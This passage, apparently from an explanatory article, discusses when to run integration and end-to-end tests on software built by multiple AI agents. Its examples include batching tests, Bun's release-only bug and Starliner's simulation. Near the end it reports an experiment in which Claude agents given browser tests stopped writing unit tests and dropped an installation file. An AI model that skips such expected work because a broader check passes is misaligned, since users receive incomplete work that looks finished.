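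These sums count an hour of testing the same as an hour of correction, and they assume that every later part depends on the faulty one. When no other part builds on the faulty one, as when agents translate separate files, testing late adds little work. Testing late is much riskier for a chain of requests like BOBA-Bench's.

Sixteen machines can test the versions produced by each merge in parallel and finish in 30 minutes, using the same 8 hours of computing. One of Wacker's readers had used about 300 machines to get end-to-end results within 12 minutes of every commit. Wacker replied that he had worked on teams that couldn't even build their software in 12 minutes.

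*Each One Correct, Together They Explode*, a guide to working with several agents, recommends an integration test whenever an agent finishes a piece of work, since hourly integration limits the loss to about an hour's work. Cuadron and Gupta are more selective, recommending that users run or try a feature before asking for the next one if the next one depends on it. If the test is slow, it therefore makes sense to check the parts that many others use as soon as they are merged, and the rest in batches.

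### When less is enough and when more is needed

Some projects can get by with very few end-to-end tests. Their parts need to exchange little, and a program should check what they exchange, as Dafny does with contracts and Mycelium does with its cells. Stand-ins should pass the same tests as the parts they replace. Failures should also be obvious and easy to undo. If the clip site crashes on its first visitor, for example, someone will notice and restore the old version.

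Even then, it is worth keeping one run of the main task from the user's input to the user's output, because testing each part separately can't reveal a missing connection between them. When a feature is divided into tasks, Raph suggests checking that one of them is to verify the complete flow. Otherwise nobody is responsible for that run, as with the tenth test in Beck's example.

Failures that can look like success need more checking. One run is enough to reveal a crash, but catching a ten-hour recording whose length is shown as 0:36 takes a run with a long recording and someone who knows its real length. Checking order and timing also takes longer runs, because a test that starts in the middle relies on an assumed starting state. Work by agents that could not see each other's requests needs more integration tests than work by agents that shared a design. If others will build on the result,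 it should be checked before they start.

Testing under the conditions of use matters as much as the number of tests. Bun's list item went missing only in the version that users got, so no number of tests on the debug build would have found the fault. For intermittent faults such as the gateway's, testing before release can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, so the product also needs a check that keeps running while people use it.

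The parts still need their own checks even when the check of the whole is stronger. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, all three Claude agents without the browser tests wrote unit tests and included the file that lets other developers install the library. None of the six agents with the browser tests did either, even in the four runs where the pages used the library.

Projects whose failure can't be undone need the most end-to-end checking. Starliner needed a simulation that ran long enough to reach the engine burn and used the real propulsion controller instead of the emulator. Any later change to the software or hardware would be a reason to run the simulation again.
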